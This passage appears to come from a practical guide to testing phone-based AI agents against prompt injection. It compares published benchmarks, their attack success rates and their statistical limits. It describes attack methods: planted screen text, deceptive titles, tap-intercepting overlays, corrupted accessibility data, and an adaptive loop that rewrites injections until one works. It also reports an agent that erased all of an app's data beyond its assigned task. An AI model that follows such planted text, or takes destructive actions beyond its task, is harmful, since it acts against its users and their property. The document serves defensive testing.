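An agent can also cause harm by completing its task. *DIBench* (Hu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to choose from a list, for example the cheapest product or the best-rated hotel. The agents attempted each task with clean content and with a deceptive title or picture, ten times each by default. On screens from seven commercial apps, the agent made a choice in 42.0% of runs with clean content and 72.4% with deceptive content. In 45.8% of the runs, the agent picked the attacker's option when shown the deceptive content but not in the matching clean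 run.

If the user asks for the cheapest washing powder, a test should check which product is in the basket and whether the assistant placed an order.

A test that checks only for the planned harm can miss others. In a trial by Liu and colleagues, an agent had to delete one recipe from an app, and injected text claimed that the task was impossible in order to make the agent give up. Instead, the agent tried to repair the app by going to the phone's settings and erasing all the app's data, including every recipe. The window test should therefore compare the state of the whole house before and after, including the lights and boiler.

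### Four test suites

A team can borrow attacks and checks from published test suites, but has to examine closely what the attacker can do in each one. The table lists the newest first. MobileProbe is from Jin and colleagues, and AgentScan is from Wu and colleagues.

| Suite | What the attacker can do | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Place text in an app or a false dialog in an altered app, and revise it after watching the agent | A harmful end state, or pressing "Accept" in the dialog | 85.1 to 86.3% for three agents |
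| *MobileWorldSafety* | Place fixed text in mail, web pages, posts, stored files or tool results | Carrying out all or part of the attack, among runs that reached the text | 40.4 to 66.9% for six agents |
| Liu and colleagues | Place fixed text in parts of the screen that outsiders can edit | Taking the misleading action | 28.8% on average for hand-written attacks |
| Wu and colleagues | Mainly run an app on the phone, with overlay permission if needed | Mostly reaching a page the researchers control, or disrupting the task | 6.3 of 11 attack types per agent on average |

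MobileWorldSafety has 142 tasks in 13 real Android apps, each adapted from an ordinary task. A program first checks the final state of the phone. If the result is unclear, a language model reads the record of the run and assigns one of five labels: the agent carried out the attack, carried out part of it, resisted and finished the task, resisted but failed the task, or never reached the attacker's text. People agreed with the model's label in 92.1% of the 76 unclear runs they checked.

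The suite's success rate excludes the last group. This is sensible for measuring how an agent reacts to an injection, but it affects comparisons between capable and weak agents. The next table shows two of the published results, recalculated.

| Way of counting | Gemini 3 Pro | MAI-UI-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full and partial attacks, among runs that reached the text | 87 of 130 (66.9%) | 36 of 89 (40.4%) |
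| Full and partial attacks, among all tasks | 87 of 142 (61.3%) | 36 of 142 (25.4%) |
| Full attacks only, among all tasks | 76 of 142 (53.5%) | 29 of 142 (20.4%) |

The suite's middle labels are also useful for judging defences. When the researchers told Qwen3.5 in its standing instructions not to trust outside content, its attack success rate fell from 51.6% to 37.0%. Runs in which it resisted the attack and finished the task rose only from 58 to 60, while runs in which it resisted but got stuck rose from 2 to 20. A three-layer defence that included an injection scanner brought the attack success rate down to 35.7%, but its 45 successful attacks in 126 runs hardly differ from the 47 in 127 with the instruction.

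Instructions in tool results misled the agents least often of the five carriers. This is mildly encouraging for the running example, whose assistant reads mail and calendar through tools. But the suite didn't test the same text both in a tool result and on a screen, so the carrier may not be the reason for the difference.

The two 2025 suites are now history. Their rates describe old models, though their designs are still useful.

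The "Hijacking JARVIS" benchmark, from July 2025, tested seven agents on 58 live tasks in eight apps. Most of the agents used GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, some text-based ones also ran on DeepSeek-R1, and CogAgent used its own model with 9 billion parameters. The benchmark also included 840 single-step tasks based on 210 screenshots from commercial apps, and for these it added DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the models tested.

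Liu and colleagues compared three levels of effort by the attacker. A bare instruction to click something, leave the page or end the task misled the agents in 9.8% of cases on average. Adding a mention of the user's task raised this to 24.8%, nearly as high as the 28.8% for custom text written by people. A team should worry most about the second level, because a program can produce such text for thousands of tasks.

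AgentScan, from May 2025, applied 11 attack types to nine agents: five research frameworks running on GPT-4o and four anonymized commercial products. For most attacks, the researchers ran ten trials with ten different tasks. Transparent windows that intercepted taps worked in all ten trials on every framework and on two of the commercial agents. The paper's introduction says that every agent fell for this attack, but its results list two that resisted.

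Text planted on the screen misled each of the five frameworks in at least two of ten trials, but never misled three of the four commercial agents. The fourth could read the screen as images or as a list of interface elements. It followed the planted text in eight of ten trials when it used images and in none when it used the list. Corrupting the list misled the agent nine times when it used the list and twice when it used images. A team whose assistant can read the screen in both ways should test each separately.

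### Why the rates can't be set side by side

The success rates for attacks on phone agents in these suites, 28.8% in 2025 and 85% in 2026, don't establish a trend, because only the attacker in the 2026 test can revise the text and try again. The agents, models and tasks also differ.

The definition of a successful attack varies even within a test suite. In the tests by Jin and colleagues, an attack that uses planted text to disrupt the user's task succeeds if the agent fails that task. One agent, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, failed 73.5% of the ordinary tasks with no attack, so the 81.0% success rate for disruption attacks against it probably includes some failures that would have happened anyway. Ordinary task failures don't inflate the success rates for attacks that steal data or change something, which ranged from 85.2 to 91.7% across the three agents.

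Comparisons are more reliable between agents tested in the same suite, against the same attacks and under the same rules. The most useful comparison for the team is between two versions of its own assistant.

### What a count supports

In several of the trials with hidden screen text, the attack succeeded in all 20 runs. If the runs are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of 20 successes is *p*²⁰. This is about 5% when *p* is 0.86, and less when *p* is lower. The true success rate is therefore above about 86%, with 95% one-sided confidence.

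The same calculation works in reverse. If an attack never succeeds in *n* runs, the highest true rate that is still plausible at this confidence is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs without a success | True rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The two tests at the start of this section have 60 attack runs each because a team needs at least 59 runs, with no successful attacks, to claim a success rate under 5%. That rate is still high for an attack that anyone can send to thousands of households. To claim less than 1%, a team needs 299 runs with no successful attacks, or a control that doesn't depend on the model.

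Small trial counts also make the size of an improvement look more certain than it is. When Wu and colleagues added checks to one framework, Mobile-Agent-v2, attacks using planted screen text went from succeeding in ten of ten trials to two of ten. The checks clearly helped, but with so few trials, the true success rate could still be about 51%.

These limits apply only to the conditions that the team repeated. If all 60 runs use the same invitation, the team learns a good deal about that invitation but little about other wordings. Running 60 different invitations once each covers more wordings but gives almost no information about any single one. A reasonable plan is to test perhaps 20 wordings three times each and report the result for each wording, because one that works all three times would barely change the overall average.

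An average failure rate is the wrong standard for the household's safety goals. If a window moves towards a child in even one run out of 300, the team needs to fix the fault before shipping the agent.

### Attackers who try again

A fixed test can make an agent look safer than it is, because the agent may take a path that never reaches the planted text, or the text may suit a different app or task. Jin and colleagues designed MobileProbe to remove both problems, using 83 attacks in 12 apps on emulated phones.

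1. The agent does the ordinary task once, and the system records its path.
2. The system marks the pages on that path where an outsider could have placed content. It picks the page that best fits the attack and where the agent is about to do something consequential.
3. A language model drafts several injections for that page, and a filter discards those that look out of place.
4. The agent repeats the task with an injection in place. A model judges how far the agent went along with it and rewrites the most promising versions. This continues until an attack succeeds or the system has used 15 live runs.

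When a security expert chose in advance where to plant the text, the agents missed it in 12.0 to 22.9% of tasks, depending on the agent. Choosing the location from each agent's own path reduced this to between 3.6 and 6.0%.

The wording mattered much more. In the same locations, templates adapted from earlier suites succeeded in 6.8% of cases against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.0% against an agent that combined it with a smaller model for finding buttons, and 34.5% against GUI-Owl. With adaptive wording, all three rates were above 85%. Without the step of watching the agent, rewriting the text and trying again, the rate against Gemini fell to 28.5%, so that step accounted for most of the gain.

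The 85% is the share of cases in which a search with up to 15 live runs found a working attack, not the chance that a stranger's first message will succeed. The system could also watch the agent work and place content directly on the emulated phone. An attacker in the running example could install the assistant and rehearse in much the same way, but wouldn't know what else was in the victim's mailbox or which path the assistant would take there.

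Repetition helps even an unskilled attacker. If an injection has a 12% chance of working and attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 15 succeeds is 1 − 0.88¹⁵, or 85%. Twenty runs without a success can't rule out a 12% chance. The agent could therefore pass every run of a fixed test of the calendar invitation, even though an attacker who sent 15 invitations would usually succeed.

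The victim may not notice the attack either, because a user whose task was completed, such as an order for washing powder, would have no reason to check the log. When Gemini could complete the ordinary task and an attack stole data or changed something, the agent still finished the user's task in 68.1% of cases.

For its own tests, the team should give a tester the assistant and a limited number of attempts, and let the tester adjust the attack after each failure. The injections that work then become fixed tests for later versions. The team should run each of them again before reporting a success rate, because the tester selected them for succeeding once and some may have done so by chance.

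### Where the published tests are thin

Most published tests use research agents on Android, without a physical device. There are exceptions to each of these limits, but none makes up for the missing coverage.

Wu and colleagues tested phone makers' own agents on retail phones, and two manufacturers acknowledged the findings. The paper doesn't name the four products and is inconsistent about which came from phone makers, so a buyer can't look up the results for a particular phone. SafeBreach's attacks on Gemini and the comparison of Doubao with Aura also tested first-party agents, but SafeBreach gave no success rates, and the Doubao tests included only ten indirect injections.

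None of the 13 apps in *MobileWorldSafety*, which include mail, maps and shopping, controls devices in a home. Its "personal safety" category covers leaks of information such as a home address. Nassi and colleagues moved physical windows through Gemini but did not report a success rate. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) tests whether agents respect limits that users leave unstated, and its possible scenarios include unlocking a smart lock at the wrong time. It has no attacker, but a team could use the idea to test for agents' mistakes.

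**iPhones.** *iOSWorld* (2026) reports that interactive tests of phone agents target Android and not native iOS apps. *Implicit Intelligence* is a partial exception, because its scenarios are set in an iOS environment. *iOSWorld* helps fill the gap, but it measures whether agents can do their tasks, not whether they resist attacks. Android results may not carry over to iPhones, because Siri AI also draws on a system-wide index of app content that the Android suites don't include.

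Existing tests leave two further gaps for the running example. The assistant reads the shopping app through Android's accessibility data, but *Not an A11y* (2026), a study of attacks through that data, notes that most injection tests place their text in documents, web pages or tool results. The assistant also receives notifications directly, and both 2026 suites in the table omit them. The team has to write its own tests for these two routes.

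### When to reopen the threat model

A test result applies only to the version the team tested. *ClawSafety* (2026), a set of 120 attack scenarios for personal agents, treats safety as a property of the model, the code around it, the tools and the workflow together. A change to any of these, even one the team considers minor, can invalidate an earlier result.

| Change | What could go wrong | What the team should redo |
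|---|---|---|
| New tool | It gives a session that reads strangers' text a way to send data out | The table of dangerous combinations, and the tests for every session that can use the tool |
| New model | It follows instructions that the old one ignored, or makes different mistakes | All tests that depend on the model's behaviour |
| New app permission | The assistant sees or operates something the diagram leaves out | The crossings, the data inventory and the tests for that route |
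| New connected device, or a new app that controls one | A tap or command moves something the safety goals don't cover | The safety goals, the list of unsafe commands and the tests of the device's own limits |
| Incident | An attack or mistake is easier or more harmful than the rating says | The rating, and a new test that reproduces what happened |

Changing the model has had large effects even when the agent's code stayed the same. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, hand-written attacks misled one agent in 34.1% of cases with GPT-4o and 47.4% with GPT-4o mini. More elaborate code doesn't necessarily help. In *MobileWorldSafety*, attacks on Qwen3.5 succeeded 52.3% of the time in a framework with separate parts for planning, memory and checking its own actions, and 51.6% of the time in a simple one.

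Some of these changes happen without the team doing anything. The provider may update its model under the same name, the user may install the app for a new door lock, or a companion app may stop requiring a PIN. The team should ask the provider for a fixed, dated version of the model, and have the assistant report when an app that can physically move something is installed on the phone.

Jin and colleagues recommend periodically retesting agents as developers update them. A short weekly test can catch a large change but will miss some smaller ones. If an update raised an attack's success rate from zero to 10%, a test of 20 runs would still include no successful attacks about one time in eight.

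Incidents involving other assistants also count. If a researcher publishes a new way past Gemini's confirmations, the team should try it on its own assistant that week. Near misses count too, such as a log entry where the home platform refused a command to open a window. Although the command failed, either an attacker or a misreading got as far as the last control.
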